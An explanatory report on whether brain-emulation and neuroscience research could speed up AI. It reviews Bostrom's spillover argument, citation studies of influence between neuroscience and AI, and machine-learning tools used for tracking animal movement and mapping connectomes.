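# The flow of ideas from AI to neuroscience, and whether brain research can still speed up AI

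## The worry that brain research speeds up AI, and the claim that it is out of date

Whole brain emulation is a proposed kind of software that would reproduce a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has achieved it for any animal, though neuroscientists have basic computer models that cover every neuron of a worm, a larval zebrafish or a fruit fly. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years and a human one within a few decades.

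Some people want emulation for medicine or the study of consciousness, and others want it for AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. The second group reasons that a digital copy of a decent person would start out with human motives, which engineers do not know how to build reliably into an AI made from scratch. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reported an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer route to artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human ability). Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, describes a more recent meeting in Berkeley, where some sixty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders looked for emulation methods that could be ready before such an AI arrived. The sceptical post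 *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that most of the value of investing now lies in a narrow scenario in which a worldwide moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature.

Supporters of brain emulation have long worried that their research could speed up AI. To copy a brain, researchers must first learn a good deal about brains, and AI developers can read what they publish. An advance in AI capabilities that results from brain research done for another purpose is a spillover. If spillovers come early and are large, a project meant to make AI safer could hasten the kind of AI it was supposed to forestall. A newer view holds that this worry is out of date, because AI took the lead without much help from neuroscience and ideas now flow mostly from AI to neuroscience.

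### Emulation, neuromorphic AI and deep learning

An emulation has to work the way a brain does, not just produce output that looks right. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Schons, who led a 2025 survey of the field, defines emulation as "replicating the very architecture that gave rise to the behavior". This takes three kinds of work. Researchers record what neurons do in a living brain, using implanted electrodes or proteins that glow when a cell is active. They map the wiring, usually by slicing a dead brain very thinly, imaging the slices and tracing each neuron through them. The finished map is called a connectome. Then they write equations for the neurons and tune their numbers, such as how fast a cell recovers after firing, until the model's activity matches the recordings.

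The tuning is the step that lacks enough data. According to Schons, no experiment has recorded every neuron in the brain of an adult animal. The most complete recording so far covers about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* for a few minutes.

In deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, engineers build a network of simple units in many layers and feed it text or images. They compare its predictions with the originals and use the error to adjust the strengths of the connections, a procedure called backpropagation. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) compares this process with building a brain emulation and stresses how little the network's internal architecture resembles a brain's. Schons compares a language model to an aeroplane, which flies with jet engines and a metal frame rather than feathers and flapping muscles.

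Neuromorphic AI lies between the two. Its builders take principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes it as AI "with elements cribbed from biology" but not implemented in a fully realistic way. It is easily confused with neuromorphic chips, which are processors whose circuits imitate neurons, often by exchanging brief pulses and usually to save energy. An engineer can run neuromorphic AI on ordinary processors, or use a neuromorphic chip to run a program that takes nothing from the brain.

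The boundary between neuromorphic AI and deep learning is not sharp. Artificial neurons began as simplified models of real ones, so under a broad definition every deep network is slightly neuromorphic. People disagree about how much AI has drawn from neuroscience partly because they define "neuromorphic" more or less broadly.

### The original argument

Bostrom gave the worry its best-known form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

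1. An emulation needs scanning methods, wiring maps and working models of neurons.
2. Researchers will get these piece by piece, so for a long time they will have parts of a brain in software and no whole one.
3. Some of the parts will reveal principles that help to make brains intelligent.
4. AI developers can use a principle without waiting for the rest of the brain.
5. So a push towards emulation will probably yield neuromorphic AI first.

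A fruit fly model from 2024 illustrates what a part looks like. According to Schons, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, took the wiring diagram of all 140,000 neurons in the fly's brain, sent simulated sugar signals into the digital taste neurons and let activity spread through the network. The resulting patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming. Most of the virtual brain stayed inactive, and the model did not learn or fly. Still, researchers could use it to study how that one circuit turns a taste into a movement.

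The third step is the one that needs defending, because on Bostrom's own account emulation might need no new theory of how cognition works. A team could copy the components faithfully without understanding the whole, so it is not obvious that the work would reveal any principles. Bostrom replied that it would still produce anatomical data and improve models of cortical networks, and that other people could use both. The book gives two historical examples of such borrowing. Early artificial neurons drew on neuroanatomy, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward, drew on behaviourist psychology. It also lists questions about the brain whose answers might be useful to AI, including how the brain stores structured information in memory and whether the cortex repeats some standard processing unit. The forecast in The Conversation is that before emulation efforts achieved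 even a crude and distorted human mind, "they would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI".

The worry depends largely on neuromorphic AI being less safe than other kinds. Bostrom thought it probably was, for two reasons. People can successfully copy a mechanism without understanding it. And a system assembled from borrowed mechanisms would not by default have human motives, the feature that made emulation attractive. Bostrom held this only as an expectation across many possible designs, and allowed that some AI built from scratch would be less safe than some neuromorphic AI.

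If emulation is the best outcome, AI built from scratch the next best and neuromorphic AI the worst, a society that aims for emulation may get neuromorphic AI instead, in which case it would have done better to aim for AI built from scratch. Bostrom calls this kind of link a technology coupling, in which developing one technology reliably leads to another. The verdict on emulation was therefore conditional. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the passage, promoting emulation makes more sense for someone who is pessimistic about controlling AI by other means, is fairly relaxed about neuromorphic AI, and expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time.

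A smaller group had reached a similar position earlier. After its 2011 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit concerned with AI risk, held a two-day workshop. The workshop report gave reasons to think that neuromorphic AI would probably come before whole brain emulation (WBE). In *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a forum thread about the report, one participant quoted its conclusion: the group's best guess was that "humanity should not accelerate WBE-related tech". The deciding reason was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner, which the group thought was worse. The group also admitted to many shortcomings in how it had gathered its opinions.

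The thread also quotes a figure of roughly 14% from the report. This was the group's estimate of the chance of a good outcome if AI built from scratch came first. It is not the probability that neuromorphic AI comes before emulation, and it does not measure how much brain research would speed up AI.

One commenter in the thread objected to the neuromorphic-first reasoning itself, arguing that a developer with a model of a neuron is about as far from neuromorphic AI as a developer with a transistor is from ordinary AI, because the hard part is arranging the components. Another replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for making intelligence, that the brain is a working example of how to arrange them, and that some of its subsystems are simple enough to simulate early. They did not settle whether knowing how the parts work reveals how to arrange them, and neither had an experiment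 to cite.

### The case that emulation research does net harm

A more recent forum essay takes the worry further. Its writer thinks a finished human emulation would be very good for humanity, because a person running as software could think faster, improve their own abilities and perhaps end the danger from other AI. But the writer also thinks that solving only some of the problems of emulation, anywhere between 5% and 95% of them, would be quite bad. A real research programme is far more likely to stop in that range than to get past it.

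The two percentages illustrate the shape of a curve and were not calculated. The curve rests on a claim about partial brain emulations, the writer's term for any software that captures some of what makes human brains powerful. This includes a very accurate long-term model of one neuron, and the tools for making such a model. Some brain regions are harder to reach, record and model than others, so progress will be patchy. The writer thinks it very unlikely that a scanner would yield nothing for most of its development and then deliver a complete brain all at once, a path that would avoid the dangerous middle.

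On this view, a partial brain emulation is dangerous because it would need many features of a human brain before anyone could trust it with human values, but far fewer before an AI company could profit from it. Machine learning widens this gap. Where researchers cannot measure how some part of the brain works, they will be tempted to train a substitute, and the result may behave like a person for thirty seconds and then drift as its inhuman way of learning takes over. Each substitute makes the system more capable but weakens the reason for trusting it.

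The essay also considers three obvious ways to avoid the problem. A project could work in secret until it achieved emulation, but the writer doubts that anyone could keep so large an effort from leaking. A team could withhold the dangerous part by copying the brain's electrical activity without the slower chemistry of learning. The result, however, could not form new ideas or lasting memories, and would be hardly more useful than a present-day language model. A team could also copy the brain without trying to understand it, but the copying methods would work on a piece of cortex before they worked on a whole brain.

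The writer, who disclaims expertise in neuroscience and describes the opinions as mostly recent, qualifies the worry in three ways. Connectomics might be an exception, because a wiring map need not reveal how the brain learns. The balance might also change if another group had already extracted the important algorithms, since an emulation project would then have little left to reveal. The writer is also less worried about ordinary neuroscience than about research aimed at emulation, because ordinary neuroscience seems unlikely to produce powerful partial emulations soon.

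Thirty researchers from neuroscience, AI and AI safety met in Oxfordshire in May 2023 to discuss whole brain emulation. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) mentions past concerns that the neuroscience behind emulation might boost AI without helping safety, and reports "no consensus on this issue". It adds that progress towards emulation might "fast-track AI progress", but might also offer new ways for people to supervise AI systems. One speaker, Lisa Thiergart, advised treating the confidentiality of technical insights as important, which makes sense only if some of those insights could be useful to others.

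### The claim that the worry is out of date

Bostrom wrote when it was still reasonable to expect that AI might stall until somebody understood the brain better. The case against the worry begins with AI's progress since then. Developers went from classifying pictures to building systems that write, program and reason. They did this with larger networks, more data, more computing power and a great deal of engineering, while there was still no human connectome and neuroscientists had yet to settle most of the questions on Bostrom's list.

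Brain researchers now depend on machine learning for much of their work, and at the Foresight Institute's meeting Niccolò Zanichelli said that it had revolutionised connectomics. The "reversed flow" is the claim that machine learning now gives neuroscience more than it receives.

A defender of the counterclaim can build a strong argument from these two observations. Developers whose methods already work, and improve with more spending, have little reason to search the brain for others. Brain research that relies on AI tools will tend to trail the AI that supplies them. By the time emulation projects uncover a useful principle, AI developers will probably have found it themselves or found something better. Bostrom's scenario also needed neuromorphic AI to overtake AI built from scratch, and if AI built from scratch is already far ahead, brain research may no longer be able to change which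 comes first. On this account, the worry was reasonable in an earlier period of AI but is now out of date.

People who say this can mean at least three different things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

They may mean that neuroscience never gave AI much, and that the famous borrowings were loose analogies, or names that engineers attached to ideas they had worked out by mathematics and trial. This historical claim would remove the precedents that Bostrom relied on. Relevant evidence includes how AI papers cite neuroscience and where particular techniques came from. The forum essay partly accepts the claim, reporting its writer's impression that not much has flowed from brains to AI so far. It still holds to the worry, because it attributes the lack of borrowing to neuroscience not having got far enough yet to offer much.

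They may instead mean that the study of brains and animals contributed a lot to AI, including to artificial neurons and reinforcement learning, but stopped doing so once deep learning took off. Testing this claim requires finding out which improvements in current AI systems began as findings about the brain, and whether those systems would have done as well without them.

Or they may mean that neuroscience cannot give AI much in future, however far it advances. This forecast needs a reason why better brain data would not help. One possible reason is that engineers will reach the useful ideas first. Another is that whatever is left to learn from the brain is tied to its biology, with its slow cells and limited energy supply, and would be of little use on a computer. A person could believe either while accepting that every technique on Bostrom's list came from the study of living things.

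## How the direction of influence between neuroscience and AI is measured

Most attempts to measure influence between neuroscience and AI rely on counting citations, which databases record for millions of papers. When an AI paper cites a study of the visual cortex, an analyst can count the citation as one sign that neuroscience influenced AI. Adding up the citations in each direction gives a rough estimate of how much each field takes from the other.

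A computer can add up the totals, but an analyst has to decide beforehand which papers belong to which field, and afterwards what to compare the totals with. Either decision can change the result.

### Assigning papers to fields

The usual method is to sort papers by journal, since the large databases label every journal with one or more subjects, but these labels differ between databases. In *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023) found that in 2021 the Web of Science database labelled 281 journals as neuroscience, while the SCImago database labelled 608. SCImago filed the journal *Neurocomputing* under both neuroscience and computer science, while Web of Science filed it only under computer science. So if a machine-learning researcher cites an article in *Neurocomputing*, an analyst using SCImago can count the citation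 as influence from neuroscience on AI, while one using Web of Science will count it as a citation within AI.

Another method is to search titles and abstracts for words from a list. This finds AI work in any journal but misses papers that use AI without mentioning it in the abstract. Analysts can also use a language model to sort papers. For The Transmitter's *What are the most cited neuroscience papers from the past 30 years*, a data analyst collected papers from 12 leading journals and had Google's Gemini model remove those that were not about neuroscience. Other analyses first divide the field into smaller groups. *The evolving landscape of neuroscience* maps the field's research clusters and separates "insular" clusters, whose members mainly cite their own work, from "integrative" ones that connect several areas.

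AI researchers publish much of their work in conference proceedings and preprints, which a dataset built from journals leaves out. Fontaine and colleagues used only journals and acknowledged this problem. The omission affects measures of neuroscience's influence on AI more than the reverse, because the missing papers are the ones in which AI researchers would cite neuroscience.

### Counts, shares and growth rates

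Suppose an analyst has settled all this and counts the papers in each field that cite the other. The numbers below are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers published | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| AI papers that cite neuroscience | 100 (10%) | 600 (3%) |
| Neuroscience papers published | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Neuroscience papers that cite AI | 20 (2%) | 300 (15%) |

Whether neuroscience's influence on AI appears to be rising or falling depends on the measure. The number of AI papers that cite neuroscience has grown sixfold, but their share of all AI papers has dropped from 10% to 3% because the total number of AI papers grew twentyfold.

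The comparison between directions also depends on the measure. In year 10, twice as many AI papers cite neuroscience as neuroscience papers cite AI, so neuroscience is still the larger source by count. By share, AI is the larger source, because a neuroscience paper is five times as likely to cite AI as an AI paper is to cite neuroscience. The number of neuroscience papers citing AI also grew faster, fifteenfold against sixfold, but this is partly because it started at only 20. It rose by 280, while the number of AI papers citing neuroscience rose by 500.

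Countries rank differently depending on whether their research is measured by article count, growth or citations. ETO, a project that tracks research output, counts articles that combine AI and neuroscience by country for 2019 to 2024. The United States has 2,868 and China 2,839, but American output grew by 57% over the period and Chinese output by 144%. India leads on both articles, with 3,993, and growth, with 254%. Yet American articles averaged 25.6 citations, nearly twice India's 13.4.

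The share measures how much attention a typical AI researcher pays to the brain. The absolute number is more relevant to someone worried about spillover, because one useful paper is enough for a developer who reads it, however many other papers ignore the brain.

### Duarte's analysis and two replies

In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra tries to measure influence in both directions using a citation analysis. Duarte argues that the connection between the fields is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. AI mostly gives neuroscience tools, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is long-established ideas about the brain rather than the latest findings.

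Duarte thinks AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles". But Duarte still regards the brain as the only known example of fully general intelligence, more efficient and flexible than current AI, and wants to strengthen the connection between the two fields.

The difference in kind is the more useful finding, because citation counts weight every citation equally, even though citations to tools and citations to concepts are hard to compare. A neuroscientist who cites a deep network has often run it on the data and could not have got the result without it or a similar tool. An AI researcher who cites a classic account of the neuron may depend on it heavily or may only be giving some history in the introduction.

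The prominence of classical concepts could mean that brain research helped AI early on and then stopped, or that findings take a long time to influence AI, in which case today's findings will become prominent later. The growing connection between the fields is also consistent with both explanations, because it could come mostly from neuroscience adopting AI tools, without AI taking anything more from the brain.

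Two commentaries published alongside the analysis in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* section argue that neuroscience contributes more than the analysis suggests. One points to the rising number of neuro-inspired AI papers, which it calls a substantial footprint. This corresponds to the sixfold increase in the invented table, where the share fell, and it is a fair point about spillover for the reason given above. The same commentary adds that many design choices in current AI tools parallel purported properties of the brain. This is weaker evidence of influence, because engineers and evolution may have arrived independently at similar solutions to similar problems.

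The other commentary argues that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence, and proposes tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields. An engineer with a doctorate in neuroscience may choose a network design because of something learned in the laboratory, then cite only machine-learning papers when writing it up. A citation graph would miss this influence. The commentary concedes that its alternative is less quantitative. It also takes more than a career in both fields to show that someone carried an idea across, since a company may have hired a neuroscientist for their mathematics.

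### How AI spreads inside neuroscience

More detailed numbers exist only for AI's influence on neuroscience. Fontaine and colleagues studied how AI entered neuroscience between 1970 and 2019. They took papers from 421 neuroscience journals, kept those with at least ten references and at least ten citations, and searched titles and abstracts for AI keywords. About 3% of the papers matched (26,374 of roughly 856,000). The share rose slowly in the late 1980s, levelled off around 1995 and climbed quickly from 2007, reaching about 10% at the end of the period.

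Ten per cent is less than one might expect if AI had already taken over neuroscience by 2019. An undercount may explain some of the gap, because a laboratory that traces neurons with a deep-learning program need not mention AI in its abstract. Other choices raise the figure, such as including *Evolutionary Intelligence*, the journal with the highest share of AI papers in the dataset. It publishes on evolutionary computation, a family of optimisation methods that many readers would not call neuroscience.

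The team next asked whether AI-related papers draw on the same disciplines as the rest of neuroscience. For each year, they ranked disciplines by how often the AI papers cited them, did the same for the other papers, and scored the similarity of the two rankings from 0 to 1. They repeated this for the disciplines that cited each group. Both scores rose, so the AI papers' citation patterns were becoming more like those of other neuroscience papers. But the AI papers still had a strong tendency to cite computer science, engineering, statistics and physics, and those disciplines cited them disproportionately often. Just 23 journals published about a third of the AI papers.

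Researchers who specialize in AI also form a separate group. Fontaine and colleagues calculated the share of papers involving AI for each of about 886,000 scientists. About 188,000 had at least one such paper, but only 5,400 had a share of at least half. These specialists had mostly started out in computer science and engineering, while the occasional users had much the same backgrounds as neuroscientists who never used AI.

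The team tested whether scientists with at least one AI paper work with scientists who have none. They compared the real network of co-authors with 100 random versions in which every scientist kept the same number of collaborators. In every year, the two groups wrote papers together less often than expected by chance. The gap widened until about 2015 and has narrowed a little since.

A follow-up study, *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (Fontaine, 2025), examined what happens to AI ideas once they enter neuroscience. It used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers with similar wording got similar numbers. A second program used these lists to place the papers on a two-dimensional map, and a third found nine clusters among them. AI papers were spread unevenly across the whole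 map. A cluster on brain networks and neurological disorders such as epilepsy contained 36% of them, and a small, dense cluster on the mathematics of neural networks contained another 22.5%.

Fontaine then measured how far a paper's influence travels. For a paper with N citing papers, at distances d₁, d₂ and so on across the map, the spread is

√((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N) ÷ d_max,

where d_max is the distance to the farthest paper on the map. A score near 0 means that only close neighbours cite the paper, and a score near 1 means that its citations come from the far side of the field. If a paper had two citations, from distances of 3 and 4, and the farthest paper lay at 10, it would score about 0.35 (these numbers are also invented). Since the 1990s AI papers have mostly scored lower than other neuroscience papers, with a sharp dip between 2014 and 2016, just as deep learning was spreading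 through science. Researchers in one area of neuroscience mostly did not take up AI work from another.

The map is only a rough guide to distance. Fontaine found that, on average, only 10.8% of a paper's 100 nearest neighbours were the same before and after the flattening. The broad regions survived better. A program that guessed a paper's subfield from its neighbours was right about 70% of the time with the full lists of numbers and 51% with the flat map.

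The study also measured how central AI terms were in each cluster's vocabulary. A term is central if it appears alongside many other well-connected terms. AI terms became less central in nearly every cluster. In the neural-network cluster, their average centrality fell from the maximum of 1 in 1983 to 0.34 in 2020. Part of that fall may come from the cluster's growth alone, since almost any term is near the centre when a cluster is young and has few terms. Fontaine interprets the decline to mean that neuroscientists can apply AI almost anywhere, but that it has not given most of their subfields new concepts.

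This agrees with Duarte's finding that neuroscience takes mostly tools from AI. Neither Fontaine study can show whether AI contributes more to neuroscience than it takes from it, because both start from neuroscience journals. Their data also stop by 2020, before large language models were widely used.

### Whether "reversed" is the right word

The claim that the flow of ideas has reversed implies that it once ran from neuroscience to AI. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) makes the fullest case that it did. Its four writers, who all worked at the AI company DeepMind, trace both deep learning and reinforcement learning to ideas from neuroscience. Besides the artificial neuron, they point to convolutional networks, which detect patterns in images layer by layer and use ideas from recordings of single cells in the visual cortex. Dropout,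 a training technique that switches off a random part of the network for each example, was motivated by the randomness with which real neurons fire.

Hassabis and colleagues trace neuroscience's influence on AI well into the deep-learning period. DeepMind's Atari-playing system of 2015 stored some of its past experiences and replayed them during training, which let it learn more from each one. They write that this technique came directly from a theory of animal memory, in which the hippocampus records events quickly and the neocortex learns from them slowly. They believe that AI papers leave many such influences unmentioned, which would mean that citation counts understate them.

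An unacknowledged influence is hard to tell from no influence, because the reference lists look the same. Hassabis and colleagues are most credible about the systems they helped to build, where they could know what the designers had in mind. But they also had a stake in the answer, since they argue in the article that neuroscience should go on guiding AI. They use "neuroscience" in what they call the widest possible sense, to include psychology and the study of behaviour as well as the brain. Much of their account of reinforcement learning depends on that definition, since the early evidence was almost entirely about behaviour rather than neurons.

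The standard examples of neuroscience influencing AI are weaker than they first appear. Convolutional networks, for instance, took their layered arrangement partly from biology, but one of their most useful features contradicts it. Kunihiko Fukushima based their forerunner, the neocognitron of 1980, on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of cats. Each cell that Hubel and Wiesel studied responded to light in one patch of the visual field, and they reported in 1959 that these patches varied a good deal in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. In a convolutional network, by contrast, every unit of a given type applies the same filter at a different position in the image. The network can therefore learn one small filter and reuse it everywhere instead of learning a separate one for each position, which is much of what makes the design practical.

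In reinforcement learning, the evidence for the direction of influence is the order of events. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published a model of animal conditioning in 1981. Over the following years they developed temporal-difference learning, in which a system improves its predictions by comparing each one with the next instead of waiting for the final reward. They applied it to conditioning in a 1990 chapter, using largely the same animal evidence as in 1981. If that evidence had been enough to suggest the algorithm, they might have found it in 1981. Their understanding of learning as an engineering problem is what changed in between. The well-known link to dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal, came later still, when neuroscientists found brain activity that fitted the algorithm.

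Hassabis and colleagues could accept nearly all of this. They say that biological plausibility is a guide, not a requirement, and that engineers should use whatever works. They also say that neuroscience can help AI without supplying a new idea. If neuroscientists find that the brain uses a known algorithm, AI researchers have a reason to keep working on it even while it performs poorly. The disagreement is about what counts as a contribution. Neuroscience gave AI a great deal if the hunches that started lines of work are counted, but much less if only the working methods are. Someone who counts only the methods may conclude that ideas have mostly flowed from engineering to neuroscience.

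"Reversed" is therefore a poor word for the history. It fits the early decades reasonably well if influence is defined generously, but under a strict definition there was never much of a flow to reverse. The claim about the present holds up better because it does not depend on what happened in 1959. The evidence supports that claim for tools but is thinner for ideas, because Fontaine found few new concepts becoming established in neuroscience and Duarte found mainly old ones reaching AI.

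### What people who worked in both fields say

Ankit Patel holds posts in neuroscience at Baylor College of Medicine and in engineering at Rice University. At a National Academies workshop in March 2024, Patel said that engineers no longer need insights from neuroscience experiments to build powerful AI, only more data and processing power (proceedings published as *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience*, 2024). Patel cited "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which Sutton, the co-inventor of temporal-difference learning, argued that building human knowledge into AI systems tends to hold them back in the long run.

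Patel concluded that grant reviewers should be sceptical when applicants promise that an experiment will advance AI. This is a little more persuasive because it runs against the financial interests of Patel's own field. Asked whether new findings about brain dynamics were already informing AI, Patel replied that the specific wiring patterns neuroscientists have found rarely appear in AI systems, but that AI researchers are intrigued by the brain's ability to learn from fewer examples. Patel still thought that studying this ability could lead to more efficient algorithms.

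David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist, has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while holding a post at Stanford. His is the kind of career the commentary on people was referring to. According to the introduction to an interview with him in The Transmitter, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while in the long term neuroscience "may still unveil secrets for AI".

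Patel, like Sussillo in his interview, distinguishes what AI needs now from what it might use later, which a citation count cannot do. But they are only two people, and neither can see what happens inside every laboratory. At the same workshop, Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that it is unproductive to treat the two fields' contributions as transactions. If an idea passes back and forth several times and changes at each step, there may be no good answer to who gave it to whom.

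### From past influence to future influence

Citation data are good evidence of researchers' habits, such as whether AI papers cite neuroscience more or less often than they used to, whether the cited work is old or new, and whether the same small group of people does most of the citing. Combined with careful reading of individual papers, they can also help establish when one field borrowed an idea from the other. They cannot show what would have happened without the borrowing. Fukushima cited Hubel and Wiesel, but citation counts cannot establish whether engineers would have come up with convolutional networks anyway, or how many years later.

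Forecasting from these data is harder, partly because ideas can take decades to move from one field to the other. Hubel and Wiesel's paper appeared 21 years before Fukushima's neocognitron, and another nine years passed before Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a practical convolutional network to read handwritten digits. When Fontaine and colleagues looked at which disciplines cite neuroscience papers, they counted citations only up to a year after publication, so that old papers would not have an advantage over new ones. That limit is sensible for comparing years, but it would have missed the influence of Hubel and Wiesel's work on Fukushima.

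Sam Gershman and Chris Summerfield, a co-author of the Hassabis article, discussed what neuroscience can still offer AI in *BI 095 Chris Summerfield and Sam Gershman*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired. In one passage, ideas from neuroscience are described as seeds, some of which might one day grow into something powerful and many of which will not. If that is right, averaging over thousands of papers is a poor way to learn about the few that matter. One principle that every AI company adopted could have more effect than all the rest together, yet it might appear in the literature as a single citation.

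New instruments may also produce a different kind of knowledge. In a forum thread on *The relative importance of existing insights extracted from neuroscience*, one participant argued that brain imaging might reveal nothing fundamental for decades, until its resolution was high enough to record brain activity at the level that matters. Another agreed that better measurements might yield insights more directly useful to AI, but still considered the current trend an important indicator.

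A long decline in AI's borrowing from neuroscience is a reason to expect less of it next year, when neuroscientists will be using much the same instruments. It is a much weaker guide to what would follow from a complete wiring diagram of a mammal's brain or a recording of every neuron in it, because AI researchers have never had either to cite.

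## Machine learning as a tool for recording, mapping and analysing brains

A complete wiring diagram of a mammal's brain is now plausible largely because neural networks can do most of the tracing. Other networks track animals' movements on video, and language models search the literature and write analysis code. Laboratories adopted these tools to save labour. How much labour they save, and at which steps, affects how much new knowledge about brains will be available to AI developers.

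### Tracking movement with DeepLabCut

To relate neural activity to behaviour, researchers need to know where an animal's limbs were at each moment. They used to mark the positions on video frames by hand or attach reflective markers to the animal. A ten-minute film at 30 frames a second has 18,000 frames, so marking by hand was practical only for short clips.

DeepLabCut, which Mackenzie Mathis, Alexander Mathis and colleagues released in 2018, marks body parts in video automatically. The user first clicks on the chosen parts, such as the snout and each paw, in a sample of frames. The developers started with a neural network trained to classify more than a million ordinary photographs. It could already detect edges, textures and simple shapes, so it only has to learn from the user's frames what the chosen parts look like in that video. In the developers' tests, about 200 labelled frames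 were enough to bring it close to the accuracy of a human labeller.

For each new frame, the network estimates how likely each body part is to be at each point in the image. The program takes the most likely point as the body part's position and reports a confidence score. The researcher can then align the resulting table of coordinates with a recording of neurons made at the same time.

The program tends to fail when a paw disappears behind the body, or when the lighting or camera angle differs from that in the labelled frames. It can also confuse the left paw with the right. Small, steady errors are harder to spot than a tracked position that jumps across the cage between two frames. To correct errors, users usually label some of the failed frames and retrain the network.

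Users have installed the package nearly a million times, according to Tompa's *How AI Is Changing Neuroscience Discovery*, an article for the Kavli Foundation, which funds some of this work. Some users study the gait of Parkinson's patients in clinical trials or the flight of mosquitoes, and professional golfers use it to analyse their swings. A later addition, SuperAnimal, learns from large collections of animal videos and can track many species without new labels. Another, AmadeusGPT, turns a plain-English question, such as how long a mouse spent in one part of its cage, into code that works out the answer. Installations are only a rough measure of use, since one laboratory may install the package many times, and they do not show how many experiments would have been impossible without it.

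### Tracing neurons in microscope images

Building a connectome begins with a stack of electron microscope images. The stack for the central nervous system of a male fruit fly contains 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 8 nanometres across. A program must assign every voxel to a cell, a step called segmentation.

One widely used program is the flood-filling network, which Google Research's *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* presented in 2018. It starts from a point inside a cell and predicts which of the surrounding voxels belong to the same cell. It then moves outwards and repeats this until it reaches the cell's membrane on every side, and starts again in another cell. People still had to correct its errors by hand.

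Those errors are either splits or merges. In a split, the program breaks one neuron into pieces, often because a branch is very thin or an image is damaged. In a merge, it joins two neurons that only touch. Merges take longer to repair and can create false connections between unrelated circuits, so engineers usually tune the program to split when in doubt. This leaves a great many pieces, roughly 90 million in the male fly, which has about 166,000 neurons.

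Human proofreaders then work through the pieces. They split false merges and accept or reject each join the program suggested between two fragments. The fragments still left over are called orphans. They have no suggested partner, so a proofreader must search the area around each one for the neuron it came from, which is slower.

In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 40,000 suggested joins that proofreaders had already accepted or rejected. The team works at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, which led the male fly project. They tested the network on another 20,000 suggestions. Only about 20% of these were correct, so people would normally spend four-fifths of their time rejecting bad ones. The network found 90% of the correct joins, and at least 90% of those it picked out were correct. A proofreader could therefore check about 4,000 suggestions instead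 of 20,000 and still find about 3,600 of the 4,000 correct joins.

Huang and colleagues also ran the network on about a million orphans that nobody had examined. It attached 200,000 of them to neurons without human checks, at an expected error rate below 3%, which could mean several thousand wrong attachments. A proofreader handles about 200 orphans a day, so this saved about four years of one person's work. Yet the share of synapses with known neurons on both sides rose by only 1.3 percentage points. The orphans were small fragments with few synapses each, and most of the important connections were already in place.

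Mouse neurons are much bigger than fly neurons and have more branches. Schons reports that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. Google's newer system, PATHFINDER, is meant to reduce this work. It first identifies short segments of neurons, then tests possible ways to join them. A network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons scores each proposed join by whether the resulting shape looks like a real neuron. Schons reports that the system cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

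Recent improvements have been smaller. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes a program that Google researchers trained to generate artificial neuron shapes, using 1,795 axons (the long fibres that carry a neuron's output) from mouse cortex. Experts could not tell its shapes from real ones. PATHFINDER made 4.4% fewer errors when artificial shapes made up 10% of its training data, mostly because it merged separate neurons less often.

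Januszewski and Rieger estimate that a 4.4% reduction in errors would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If the saving is proportional to the errors, the whole job would take about 3,600 person-years without it. Schons gives a proofreading speed of 67,200 cubic microns an hour for PATHFINDER, which implies nearly the same total for a brain of about 500 cubic millimetres. Januszewski and Rieger say that human checking is still the slowest step.

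### What a wiring map costs

The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron. Schons puts the recent cost for small animals such as flies at about $100 per neuron. Machine learning, better microscopes and faster computers all contributed to the fall. For rodents, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron.

Schons reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain at $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. The table below divides the proofreading cost by 80, assuming that PATHFINDER would work as well across the whole brain as it does in the cortex.

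| | Wellcome Trust estimate, 2023 | With 80 times less proofreading |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $200–300 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | about $90–260 million |
| Total | $7.2–21.3 billion | about $290–560 million |

The total cost falls by a factor of 25 to 38, rather than 80, because the cost of imaging stays the same. Imaging was a small part of the original estimate but makes up more than half of the new one. Even if proofreading became free, the project would still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Wellcome Trust's plan would still require running 20 electron microscopes for about five years.

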